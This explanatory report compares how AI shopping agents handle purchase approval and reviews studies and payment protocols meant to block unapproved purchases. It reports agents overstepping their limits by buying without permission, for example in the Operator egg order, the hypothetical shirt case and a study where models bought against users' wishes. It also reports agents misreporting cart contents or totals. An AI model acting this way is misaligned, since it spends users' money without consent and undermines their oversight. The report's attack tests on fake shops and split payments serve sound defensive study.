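Even so, auto-review could check a purchase that the agent doesn't notice it is about to make. Operator apparently had no such check in February 2025. OpenAI says auto-review checks certain commands that leave the agent's restricted workspace, but doesn't make clear whether a click on a shop's order button is one of them.

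## What do other companies' agents require before they buy?

Anthropic doesn't let its browser agent buy anything. Google's agent is supposed to stop before a payment and either ask the user for confirmation or let the user complete the payment. Meta's agent needs the user's approval for each purchase. Some shopping services let customers set a price in advance, then buy without asking again.

The table gives the date of each rule where known. The entries for Perplexity's Comet and Amazon's Buy for Me are less certain than the others because they describe how the products worked in 2025 rather than a written rule.

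| Product | Before a purchase | What the user sees | What enforces this | Can the user turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic, August 2026) | The agent may not buy | No question; the user places the order | Not stated | No |
| Gemini in Chrome (Google, August 2026) | The agent may ask the user to take over | The shop's checkout page | Largely the model | No option described |
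| Gemini Spark (Google, August 2026) | The agent asks or hands over | Not stated | Not stated | No option described |
| Google's computer-use model for developers (June 2026) | A safety system flags risky actions | Whatever the developer's program shows | The developer's program | Developers can disable some safety policies |
| Google's agentic checkout (March 2026) | The customer taps a button | Product, seller, prices, address and payment method | Google's checkout software | No |
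| Muse (Meta, September 2026) | The user approves each purchase | The total, with Allow and Deny buttons | A separate program and fixed buttons | Apparently not |
| Comet (Perplexity, August 2025) | The agent sometimes stopped and sometimes paid | Unclear | Apparently the model | Unclear |
| Buy for Me (Amazon, July 2025) | The customer taps a button | Unclear | The button | No |
| Auto-Buy (ShopSavvy, undated) | The service doesn't ask again | The target price, set in advance | Not applicable | The customer chooses to turn it on |

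### A ban on buying

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude operate the user's browser. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In Manual mode, Claude checks with the user before it acts. In Auto mode, it reviews its own actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when necessary. In Skip mode, it doesn't pause. Claude is not allowed to make purchases, create accounts or handle credit card data in any of the three modes.

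Under this rule, Claude may not buy anything, so it shouldn't matter whether it takes "find" to mean "buy". The rule is less convenient for a user who does want a kettle, because they have to place the order themselves even after Claude has found the right one.

Anthropic doesn't say in the guide whether the model or the surrounding software enforces the ban. It does say that the ban still applies in Skip mode, where nothing automatically checks Claude's actions. If both statements are literally true, Claude must be enforcing the ban itself, at least in that mode. If Claude then misread an order button, the ban would be no more reliable than a rule telling it to ask first. Alternatively, Anthropic may have a built-in block that it doesn't count as a check.

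Anthropic also advises people who use Auto mode to watch closely and review any work that involves money. That advice would be less necessary if software blocked every purchase, though work involving money could also include tasks other than shopping, such as preparing invoices. Auto is the default in the newer of the extension's two side panels. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* tells users to switch to Manual if they want to review every action.

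### Handing the payment back

Google's equivalent is auto browse, in which its model Gemini operates the user's Chrome browser. Before a task begins, the user reviews Gemini's plan and clicks a button to start. The user can notice at this point if Gemini plans to buy something when they only asked for prices. But they can't approve a price or a seller, because Gemini hasn't found them yet.

Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini may ask the user to take over for the payment. The user then sees the shop's own checkout page and presses the final button. An advantage over asking in a chat is that the user doesn't depend on the agent's summary, which gave the wrong total in Fowler's case.

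Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, so the handover isn't guaranteed. It also warns that Gemini might click the wrong button or add the wrong quantity to a cart.

Chrome's agent has firmer rules for opening some websites than for making purchases. The rules date from December 2025, when *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) described the browser's defenses, mainly against malicious instructions hidden in web content. 9to5Google reports that Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking or medical records sites, and requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens one. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to do the next step.

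Only the first safeguard works even if the model misidentifies what it is doing. An online grocer is unlikely to be on a list of banking and medical sites, so probably only the second safeguard would apply to an egg order.

Google's Gemini Spark, an agent for longer tasks, can use either the user's Chrome browser or one on a remote computer. Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) write in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark hands the task back to the user for payments. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists purchases among the actions that Spark is designed to ask the user to confirm. The two descriptions are compatible, since Parker's rules allow either, but they leave the customer unsure which to expect. If the agent has misread the total, a customer who only answers a question may miss the error because they may never look at the shop's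 page.

### Flags for developers

When Google's computer-use model suggests a click, a safety system may classify it as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation, according to Google's developer documentation. If the click needs confirmation, the program that a developer has built on the model must ask the user and wait for a yes before clicking.

If the response contains no safety decision, the program can treat the action as allowed. A purchase could go through without confirmation if the safety system fails to flag it or a badly written program ignores the flag. Google's threshold for flagging seems fairly low, since its example of a risky action is accepting a website's cookies.

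Developers can also disable some of the safety policies with the setting "disabled_safety_policies". Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a third-party log of changes to the documentation, records that on June 25, 2026, Google added a warning that disabling a policy doesn't guarantee that requests for confirmation will stop. A program therefore still has to be able to handle them, but nothing in this arrangement forces it to show the user an accurate price or a complete list of items.

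### A second program and fixed buttons

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Sentinel, a program that runs separately from Muse on the same remote computer. Nothing Muse does can reach the internet without Sentinel's approval. Sentinel can allow an action, block it, or send it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel first checks whether an existing policy authorizes the action.

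Like OpenAI's auto-review, Sentinel could catch an order that the agent hasn't identified as a purchase. To do so, it has to distinguish a click that places an order from one that opens the next page, though both reach the shop as web traffic. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement how Sentinel does this.

Meta's Muse browses freely but stops to ask before actions that are hard to undo. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta's designers worried people who have to approve every step would start approving without reading.

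Users can also give Muse permission for a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, so that some lower-risk actions go ahead without further confirmation. But Meta counts purchases as sensitive, and each one still needs its own approval.

Meta made the approval a fixed part of the app instead of leaving it to the conversation. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that it can type card details into the shop's form, pay through Stripe's Link, or use what is most likely Shopify's payment service. Muse displays Allow and Deny buttons before using any of these methods, and a user who declines all three can finish the order on the shop's website.

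A separate confirmation button keeps an agent from mistaking a remark about a product for permission to buy it. If a user replies "that looks good" to a picture of a kettle, an agent that looks for permission in the conversation could take this as a yes.

### What the user approves

A user can approve a purchase without knowing exactly what the agent is buying. For Muse, Stripe promises only that the customer will be asked to approve the transaction total. A request to pay through Link also names the seller, according to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*. The total and the seller's name would not reveal that Muse had picked a 0.8-liter kettle when the user wanted a 1.7-liter one at the same price from the same shop. The agent also describes the transaction to help the customer understand the request, but that description could repeat the agent's mistake.

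In Google's agentic checkout, an AI agent places an order on a shop's website after the customer taps "Buy for me". According to a March 2026 version of Google's help page, the customer sees the product, merchant, delivery address, payment method, original and current prices, and an estimated total that includes shipping and tax.

After the customer taps the button, the agent checks the shop's price against the approved amount. If the price has risen, the purchase fails and the customer isn't charged, but if it is the same or lower, the purchase goes ahead. The check can't detect that the agent has chosen the wrong color.

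In several other products, the customer also starts the purchase by pressing a button. According to Google's *Get help with your shopping in Gemini Apps*, a customer using the Gemini chatbot selects "Buy" on a product and then reviews the order. Amazon's Buy for Me works similarly. PPC Land dates Microsoft's release of Copilot Checkout to January 2026 but doesn't describe what a shopper has to approve.

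Amazon's own rules matter more than its small place in the table suggests, because its customers have fewer agents to choose from. The company blocked Muse in September and plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Shopify, which provides the software for many online shops, instead requires agents that buy for people to include a human review, according to PPC Land. A developer that stopped asking users to confirm purchases could therefore break Shopify's policy even if those users were happy not to be asked.

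### Standing orders

A standing order is an instruction to buy later if certain conditions are met. The user approves the terms in advance, and the service doesn't ask again. For example, someone who wants a kettle that costs $52 might leave the instruction "buy when the price falls below $40".

With Auto-Buy, a feature of the price-comparison service ShopSavvy, the customer sets a target price for a watched product, and ShopSavvy buys it automatically when the price drops to that level, according to ShopSavvy's *How to Use Buy It for Me (Auto-Checkout)*. Amazon also offers automatic buying at a target price.

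Like a standing order, Google's agentic checkout can start with a target price, but Google says it asks the customer for permission before buying when the price reaches that target. On its page about price tracking, Google says that customers review and approve all the details before a transaction. Digital Commerce 360's *Google debuts agentic checkout and AI Mode shopping features for the holidays* (2025) described the checkout as executing a purchase automatically once the price was in the desired range, but it also quoted Google's Vidhya Srinivasan promising that Google would always ask for permission first.

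That question is useful in the kettle example. Suppose another seller lists the kettle at $38 and charges $12.99 for delivery. The listed price is below $40, so the standing order goes through, and the customer pays $50.99 before tax. If the original shop delivers free, the customer has saved $1.01 by buying from a seller they don't know.

Google's tracked prices also leave out shipping and tax, so the same offer could trigger a notification. But Google's customer would see an estimated total and could ignore the offer. ShopSavvy's instructions call for a target price but contain nothing about a limit on the total.

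A price leaves other terms open besides the delivery charge. The $38 might apply to a smaller model or a refurbished one. If the customer didn't specify a version when setting the target, the agent could choose whichever is cheapest. When a product comes in several sizes or colors, Google's tracker lets the customer choose one but doesn't require it.

The seller is a bigger risk. A fraudulent shop can advertise any price because it won't deliver the kettle. A standing order open to all sellers would therefore favor fake shops like the one Guardio built to test Comet. Limiting the order to named shops would prevent this, but the agent would miss some genuine bargains.

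Standing orders can also stay active after the customer's circumstances change. The customer may have since received a kettle as a gift, or moved without updating the delivery address. Someone with standing orders at two services could get two kettles from a single sale, even if both services follow their instructions correctly.

A better instruction would be to buy one new 1.7-liter kettle from either of two named shops if the total, including delivery and tax, is no more than $40, and to cancel the order after 30 days. That would exclude the $50.99 purchase and most of the other mistakes. But it is much longer than what people would naturally say, so a good service would ask for these details when the customer sets the price.

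A purchase under a standing order can count as confirmed. If the kettle is bought on the agreed terms, the customer has knowingly approved it, even if they have forgotten the order. The $50.99 order is harder to classify. It met the condition "when the price falls below $40", but a customer who meant the full cost never agreed to pay that much.

General-purpose agents make it easier for users to improvise standing orders. Spark can run tasks at a set time or in response to an event, so a user could ask it to check the kettle's price each morning and buy when it drops. Under Google's rules, Spark should still ask before it buys. But Google also warns that users who are offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action, and it advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

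### Changes since 2025

Anthropic seems to have tightened its rule the most. When the Chrome extension was still a research preview, eesel AI's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome* said it was designed to ask for approval before a purchase. The extension is now not allowed to buy anything. The evidence for the earlier rule is weak, because eesel AI is another software company writing on its own blog. If its description is right, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, whose cloud browser could not pay at launch and now asks before paying.

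Anthropic has also renamed the extension's "Ask before acting" mode to Manual and its "Act without asking" mode to Skip. The ban on purchases still applies in both modes.

Google's language has shifted less clearly. When auto browse launched in January 2026, The Decoder reported that the feature would ask for confirmation before completing a purchase. By August, Google's help page listed financial transactions among the steps Gemini may hand over to the user. This could be a stricter rule or just a fuller description, since Parker had already mentioned both confirmation and handover in December.

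In May, Android Authority reported on a leaked welcome screen warning that Spark might make purchases without asking in some situations. Two months later, Coimbra and Dsilva wrote that Spark would hand payments back to the user. Google may have changed the product in between, or it may be promising a safeguard while warning that it sometimes fails, as it does for auto browse.

The March and June versions of Google's help page for agentic checkout also differ. The March version told customers who received the wrong item to contact Google, while the June version sends them to the merchant. The March version also mentioned target prices, which the June version doesn't. The March text was in British English and the June text in American English, so the differences may be regional.

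In these rules and announcements, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't attribute any change to a particular incident. Anthropic says its ban is for the user's security, and Meta says it chose when to ask the user because of the risk of careless approvals. Axios's article about Muse mentions Summer Yue's trouble with OpenClaw as an example of what can go wrong with agents, but doesn't report that the incident led to Muse's rules.

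### Few published test results

OpenAI reports how often its agents ask for confirmation when they should, but Anthropic's permissions guide, Google's help pages and Meta's launch announcement contain no comparable figure. Anthropic reports that outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past Auto mode's safety check, but its guide doesn't include their success rate.

For its first computer-use model, released in October 2025, Google relied on safety evaluations of the more general model it was based on. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* adds that Google ran further evaluations and had testers try to make the model misbehave. Results for the general model are a poor guide to how the computer-use model will handle purchases, because a model can answer questions safely and still click an order button without asking.

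Guardio's test of Comet is the closest thing to an independent result, but it did not report how often Comet bought without asking. Without such rates, shoppers can't tell whether Gemini asks before 90% or 99.9% of purchases, and Anthropic's ban is hard to compare with Meta's approval buttons. A ban that the model breaks once in 100 attempts could let through more unwanted orders than an approval prompt that the software always shows.

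## Does asking the user prevent unwanted purchases?

A confirmation stops an unwanted purchase only if the agent asks, the question describes the order correctly, and the user notices what is wrong with the order. OpenAI's recall scores, at least 98% for financial transactions in 2026, measure only whether the agent asks. Independent experiments suggest that agents ask much less reliably in harder conditions, and that people often approve things they should have refused.

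### Does the agent ask?

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether web agents obey rules such as asking before they delete a customer's record. It had 375 tasks in three business programs, with 3,057 rules attached, 322 of them about the user's consent. The agents could read the rules at every step. To obey a consent rule, an agent had to send the user a message that closely matched a set text. A simulated user always agreed, so the test measured only whether the agent asked.

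Three agents, all running on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. One agent, AWM, broke consent rules 37 times, while another, WorkArena-Legacy, broke them only 4 times. A low count doesn't necessarily mean an agent was cautious, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the step where it should ask the user. GPT-4o is now an old model, and none of the tasks had the agent check out as a customer.

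An agent can ask about a purchase only if it recognizes that it is making one. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognize risky actions. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labeled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Adding an item to a cart was low-risk, while actions with serious or irreversible consequences were high-risk. The models received a page and a proposed action and had to choose one of the three labels.

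GPT-4o recognized 24% to 55% of the high-risk actions, depending on the websites and on whether it was given a screenshot or the page's underlying text. OpenAI's o3, a version of which ran Operator from May 2025, recognized 26% to 51%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini recognized 56% to 80%, but it mislabeled most low-risk actions in one version of the test, so its score may be higher because it labeled more actions as risky overall.

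Models also overestimated risk. Zheng and colleagues describe one that labeled a "Checkout" button high-risk, although clicking it doesn't necessarily submit an order. Such an error leads the agent to ask the user an unnecessary question, while mistaking an order button for an ordinary link can cost the user money.

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) ran the test closest to everyday shopping. They told 16 models that the user had delegated a purchase and didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary. Each case described a product or hotel room, its price, the return policy and the user's main concern, such as whether shoes would fit. Fifteen people took the user's role and chose the most they would let an agent do: not buy, ask first or buy automatically.

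When a person had not allowed an automatic purchase, the models often bought anyway, at rates ranging from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Llama 4 Scout, with GPT-5.5 at 51%. The models asked first in 4% of all cases, while people chose that option in half.

Those rates are probably higher than most shoppers would see, because the instruction discouraged questions. When Shimizu and colleagues told the models to buy only if they were certain and to ask otherwise, nearly all of them refrained from buying whenever the product information was missing or contradictory. The fifteen people also disagreed considerably about when an agent should ask, so one of them might have been happy with a purchase that another would have resented.

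*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agents given 69 incomplete instructions for managing software systems. When it was unclear what the user wanted changed, the agents guessed instead of asking, and they overstepped most often on the operations that were hardest to undo. A purchase from a shop that doesn't accept returns is also hard to undo.

### Is the question accurate?

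An agent that has misread a page will probably repeat the mistake when it asks for approval. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the egg purchase, it would presumably have given him its wrong total of $19.68.

The same can happen with the items. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve people to use Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft, to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Any confirmation based on that log would have included an item that wasn't in the cart.

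Sometimes the shop's page is incomplete. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes a resort whose rate page gives a nightly price and mentions a mandatory charge but not tax. An agent could copy everything on that page correctly and still ask the user to approve too low a total. To avoid this, it would have to wait until the last page of the checkout to ask, or warn the user that the total might rise.

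Newer models seem fairly good at reporting what they spent when the records are tidy. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 current models a budget and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers and submitting an expense report. Of 960 runs, 175 failed, but only ten failed mainly because of an incorrect expense report. Other failed runs may also have contained incorrect reports. The sellers quoted explicit prices, so the agents had an easier job than Operator had with Instacart's checkout screen.

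A confirmation question can also be accurate but give the user almost no information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) criticizes products that display "Allow this action?" with no context.

Even if the agent's question is complete and accurate, the agent may not do what it described. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research in which an agent carried out a different action from the one the user approved. The software therefore has to check, after the user says yes, that the order matches what they approved.

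### Does the user notice the error?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied how 113 people who did not work in software responded to an agent's requests. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of those 7 were purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

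Some participants approved or refused every action. For others, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask. When the agent asked about the two purchases, many people agreed:

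| Unrequested purchase | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The prompts gave the price and described the purchase in plain language, so the participants weren't misled. Some probably thought the insurance was a good idea, and nobody was spending real money. But the results show that users can approve a purchase they never requested when an agent asks them to confirm it. The percentages in the last column cover only people whose rules told the agent to ask, so they are harder to compare with the others.

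Participants who decided on every action blocked the seven unrequested ones 59.6% of the time. They let 94.1% of the necessary actions go ahead, so they weren't simply refusing whatever the agent suggested.

Checking an agent's finished work is no easier. In a second experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed twelve employees of a large technology company Magentic-UI's answers to questions that required several web pages. When an answer was wrong, participants identified it as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different questions, so part of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty.

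Several people who missed an error said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A third experiment tested an improved display, again with twelve people. They found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A neater confirmation screen could therefore reassure shoppers without helping them catch more errors.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found the same false confidence in 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants readily caught faulty code when a test visibly failed, but often missed defects that produced no warning. An unwanted item in a shopping cart is more like a defect without a warning, because the shop will process the order without showing an error.

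People also become less careful when they answer many similar questions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for safe commands.

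Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that in one test, Anthropic's testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used these results to justify making automated review the default. Few shoppers will answer 50 prompts in a row, but a customer who orders groceries every week will see much the same confirmation each time and may also become less attentive.

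Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted to clicking through familiar prompts, especially when they were in a hurry. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarizes earlier studies of website consent boxes that found the same habit.

Shops can make errors harder to see. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people supervise web agents on manipulative pages, such as those with already ticked boxes or costs revealed late. Supervision helped, but it also narrowed people's attention and tired them. Someone watching the agent type an address may not see that a box for a trial membership is already ticked.

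All three conditions have to hold, so the weakest one matters most. Suppose an agent asks before 98% of unwanted purchases, always describes them accurately, and has a user who refuses 60% of them, roughly as in Yan's study. Confirmation then stops 59% of unwanted purchases (0.98 × 0.60). Always asking would raise this to only 60%, while a user who refused 80% would raise it to 78%. Developers have published far more about how often their agents ask than about how often users notice a mistake.

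### The inconvenience of being asked

Even when asking the user prevents unwanted purchases, an agent that keeps asking leaves people with some of the shopping work they wanted it to do. A Bloomberg reporter who tried Operator at its launch had to monitor it the whole time, according to Futurism. Landymore made the same complaint about ChatGPT agent in *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*, writing that a user who has to be present to approve anything important can't leave it to work alone.

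This objection is fair against an agent that asks at every step, but much weaker against one that asks once, before payment. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one participant would rather have done the task personally than check each step. OpenAI's Isa Fulford told Wired that the agent had taken almost an hour to order cupcakes, but that this was still easier than ordering them herself. Reading a short summary before payment would hardly have changed that.

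Most people also seem to want to be asked before an agent buys something. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. In their own experiment, 37 of 63 answers ruled out an automatic purchase even when the product suited the user, the price was normal and returns were allowed.

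### Ways to ask less often

OpenAI's guide for developers recommends **asking only before payment**, but by then earlier mistakes will already have affected what is in the cart. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents and repair their errors, either at the end or at intervals that a mathematical model chose to save time. With the intermediate checks, people finished 13.54% sooner, and 81% preferred them. A short grocery list is easy to start again, but for a trip it is worth having the agent ask about the dates before it books flights and hotels around them.

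An agent that asks less often can also skip questions it should have asked. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated attacks on agents whose users became more likely to approve with every prompt. When the agents asked only about amounts and new payees, 31% of attacks succeeded, mostly through actions the agents no longer asked about. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire of prompts, and the simulation covered attacks rather than ordinary shopping mistakes. But an agent with the same policy might not ask about a wrong delivery address or a membership with a free first month.

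An agent could group related questions, such as those about the out-of-stock ice cream, the brand of bread and the delivery time. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first experiment wanted this, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting people review related actions as a batch so they can judge them together. However, one approval then covers several decisions, and a bad substitution is easier to miss in a list of twelve. Grouping also works poorly when one answer determines the next question, as when the choice of shop determines which brands are available.

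The models that Shimizu and colleagues tested almost always obeyed an explicit spending limit. When an otherwise suitable product cost 20% more than the limit, they bought it in only 0.4% of cases. Below the limit, the price had little effect on what they bought unless the instruction told them to be cautious. A limit therefore works somewhat like permission to spend up to that amount, even on something the user never requested.

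Spending limits need to cover the running total as well as each payment. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an attacker who split a payment into small pieces always succeeded unless the system also limited the total, which always stopped the attack. Users may also not want to approve spending in advance. In Yan's study, 31 of the 35 people who set their own rules chose to have the agent ask before it spent money. Their rules didn't include amounts, so some might have preferred to let the agent spend a small amount without asking.

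Shimizu and colleagues had a second, cheaper model review each proposed purchase and refer it to the user if the product information didn't settle the user's main concern. This stopped every purchase of that kind and required 181 questions, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. The second model checked only for that problem, so it would not have noticed a wrong total, and it was tested only on tidy descriptions that the researchers had written.

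Simpler programs could catch other mistakes, such as paying twice. In Chen and colleagues' test, sellers sometimes demanded a second payment for data that the agent had already bought, and the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of its demands, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. A program that compared each charge with earlier receipts wouldn't depend on the customer's model, but it would need reliable records from the shop.

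In Anthropic's test, as Hyrax reports it, the automated reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly missed. A reviewer can block such commands without asking because hardly anyone wants them, but it has to ask about a lounge pass, which some travelers would want. In Yan's study, the reviewing model flagged all seven unrequested actions, and participants still approved 46% of them. Automated review also takes some control away from users, who may be unable to see or change what it allows. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer little choice between automated review and constant prompts.

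### A model confirmation

Suppose a user has asked an agent to order milk, two loaves of bread and vanilla ice cream. A good confirmation would put anything that differs from the request first:

| Part of the order | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Differs from your request | Vanilla ice cream is out of stock, replaced with strawberry. A trial membership is in the cart, and you did not ask for it. |
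| Seller | Hillside Market, where you have ordered before |
| Items and quantities | 1 gallon of whole milk, $4.29; 2 loaves of wheat bread, $7.00; 1 pint of strawberry ice cream, $5.49; 1 trial membership, $6.00 |
| Fees, tip and tax | Delivery $5.99; service $2.00; tip $3.00; tax $0.48 |
| **Full total** | **$34.25, charged to the card saved at this shop** |
| Delivery | Your home address, tomorrow from 5 to 7 p.m. |
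| Cancellation | Groceries: free until 3 p.m. tomorrow, no refund afterwards. Membership: renews at $9.99 a month unless you cancel. |
| Your choices | Place the order, change it, or buy nothing |

Software should copy the items and prices from the shop's final checkout page into the approval request, so that the user doesn't depend on the agent's memory. If the seller, an item or the total changes after the user agrees, the approval should lapse. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested designs that tie an approval to one exact action. The designs completed all 97 ordinary tasks without blocking anything by mistake and asked an average of 0.75 questions per task, but the approvers were simulated.

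For Fowler's order, this screen would have shown $31.43 instead of $19.68, and its first line would have shown that he had asked only for a search. The same line would have shown that Smith's 72 eggs weren't on his list. In the Magentic-UI experiment, copying the items from the cart would have revealed the missing side dish. For the restaurant booking that Instinct reportedly made, the cancellation line would have shown the $200 fee while the customer could still refuse.

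A line naming the seller would have been less certain to help with Guardio's fake Walmart site, because a name copied from the page would still have been "Walmart". The software would have to check the site's address against the real retailer's, or at least warn the user that they had never ordered there.

The first line is the hardest to produce because an AI model has to judge whether an item matches the request, whereas a program can copy a price. If the model mistakenly treats eggs as part of the request, it won't flag them. The user's own words should therefore appear beside the list of items so the user can compare them.

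## Can payment systems block a purchase the user did not approve?

Payment systems can block an unapproved purchase if the order has to pass a check that the agent doesn't control. For example, if Fowler had saved only a prepaid card with $20 on it in his Instacart account, the card's issuer would have declined Operator's $31.43 order, though it would still have approved a $19 order he didn't want.

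Newer payment systems try to check more than the amount. Google's systems let the shop verify what the user agreed to buy. Those from OpenAI, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard mostly limit where an agent can spend and identify the agent. An agent that pays with a saved card on a shop's ordinary checkout page avoids nearly all of these checks.

### Google's signed mandates

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. More than 60 firms supported it, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Work on the standard is moving to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

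AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy and within what limits. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires ordinary program code to carry out every check, because a language model might misjudge one. The user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate.

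If the user is present, a purchase takes five steps:

1. The agent picks the products, and the shop draws up the order and signs it.
2. The agent writes both mandates for that order and passes them to the trusted screen.
3. The user sees the final order and approves it there.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the service that holds the user's card, such as a digital wallet. If the mandate is valid, the service releases a payment credential for this purchase.
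5. The agent gives the shop the credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the order it drew up, and its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to that order.

Both mandates include a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the shop's signed order. If the agent added a belt after the user approved a shirt, the code would no longer match, and the shop would have to refuse the order.

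The user can also approve conditions in advance and leave. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must first state how it interprets the request, and the user confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check. The conditions go into "open" mandates, which name the agent's cryptographic key so that another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs "closed" mandates for that order and sends them with the open ones.

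| Mandate | Contents | Who approves it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Conditions for the goods | The user, in advance | The shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | One exact order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The shop |
| Open Payment Mandate | Budget and permitted payment methods | The user, in advance | The wallet and, where relevant, the card network |
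| Closed Payment Mandate | One exact amount, tied to the order | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The wallet, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

A condition protects the user only if code can test it. Another of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number and price, but the agent decides what counts as "close" unless the instruction defines it, such as with a list of acceptable seating sections. A shop that isn't sure it can meet the request may require the user to come back and confirm.

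The agent writes the mandates, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent should work out what the user wants. If the agent misreads a request, the user still has to notice the mistake on the trusted screen. Many participants in Yan's study approved travel insurance they had never requested, and requiring a signature wouldn't have made them more attentive.

AP2 also doesn't always require a signature from the user's own credential. A shop or wallet may instead rely on a list of agent companies it trusts, and then the proof of consent is only as reliable as the agent company's controls. One company may also play every role in the protocol. If an agent's developer also runs the trusted screen and the wallet, fewer outsiders can catch its mistakes.

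AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. Otherwise, an agent with permission to buy one pair of shoes could buy three. But this rule relies on the agent, the least trusted participant in AP2, to follow it, so a shop or wallet would also need to track which mandates the agent had already used.

### A shirt the user only wanted to find

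*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent, "Find me a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it," and the agent orders one anyway.

Suppose the shirt costs $24 with free delivery, and the user logged in to the shop weeks ago and has a card saved there. The agent puts the shirt in the cart to check the total, then presses the order button. The shop receives an order from a logged-in customer with a valid card and submits the charge, which reaches the bank as a small payment to a familiar shop. Neither the shop nor the bank could have acted on the instruction not to buy, because only the agent's developer has it.

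An agent that connects directly to a shop's software instead of using its web pages can cause the same problem. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in a user's account without the password. Luitel points out that access a user approved weeks ago may still permit a checkout today, even if the user has now asked the agent only to search.

Now suppose the shop accepts agent orders only with a signed Checkout Mandate. The agent makes the same mistake and tries to buy the shirt, but the user hasn't signed a mandate. If the agent writes one and sends it to the trusted screen, the user sees an order for a $24 shirt and can decline. If the user doesn't respond, the shop has no signed mandate and can't complete the order. At most, the user gets an unnecessary question. So AP2 can block the purchase without a record of the words "do not buy".

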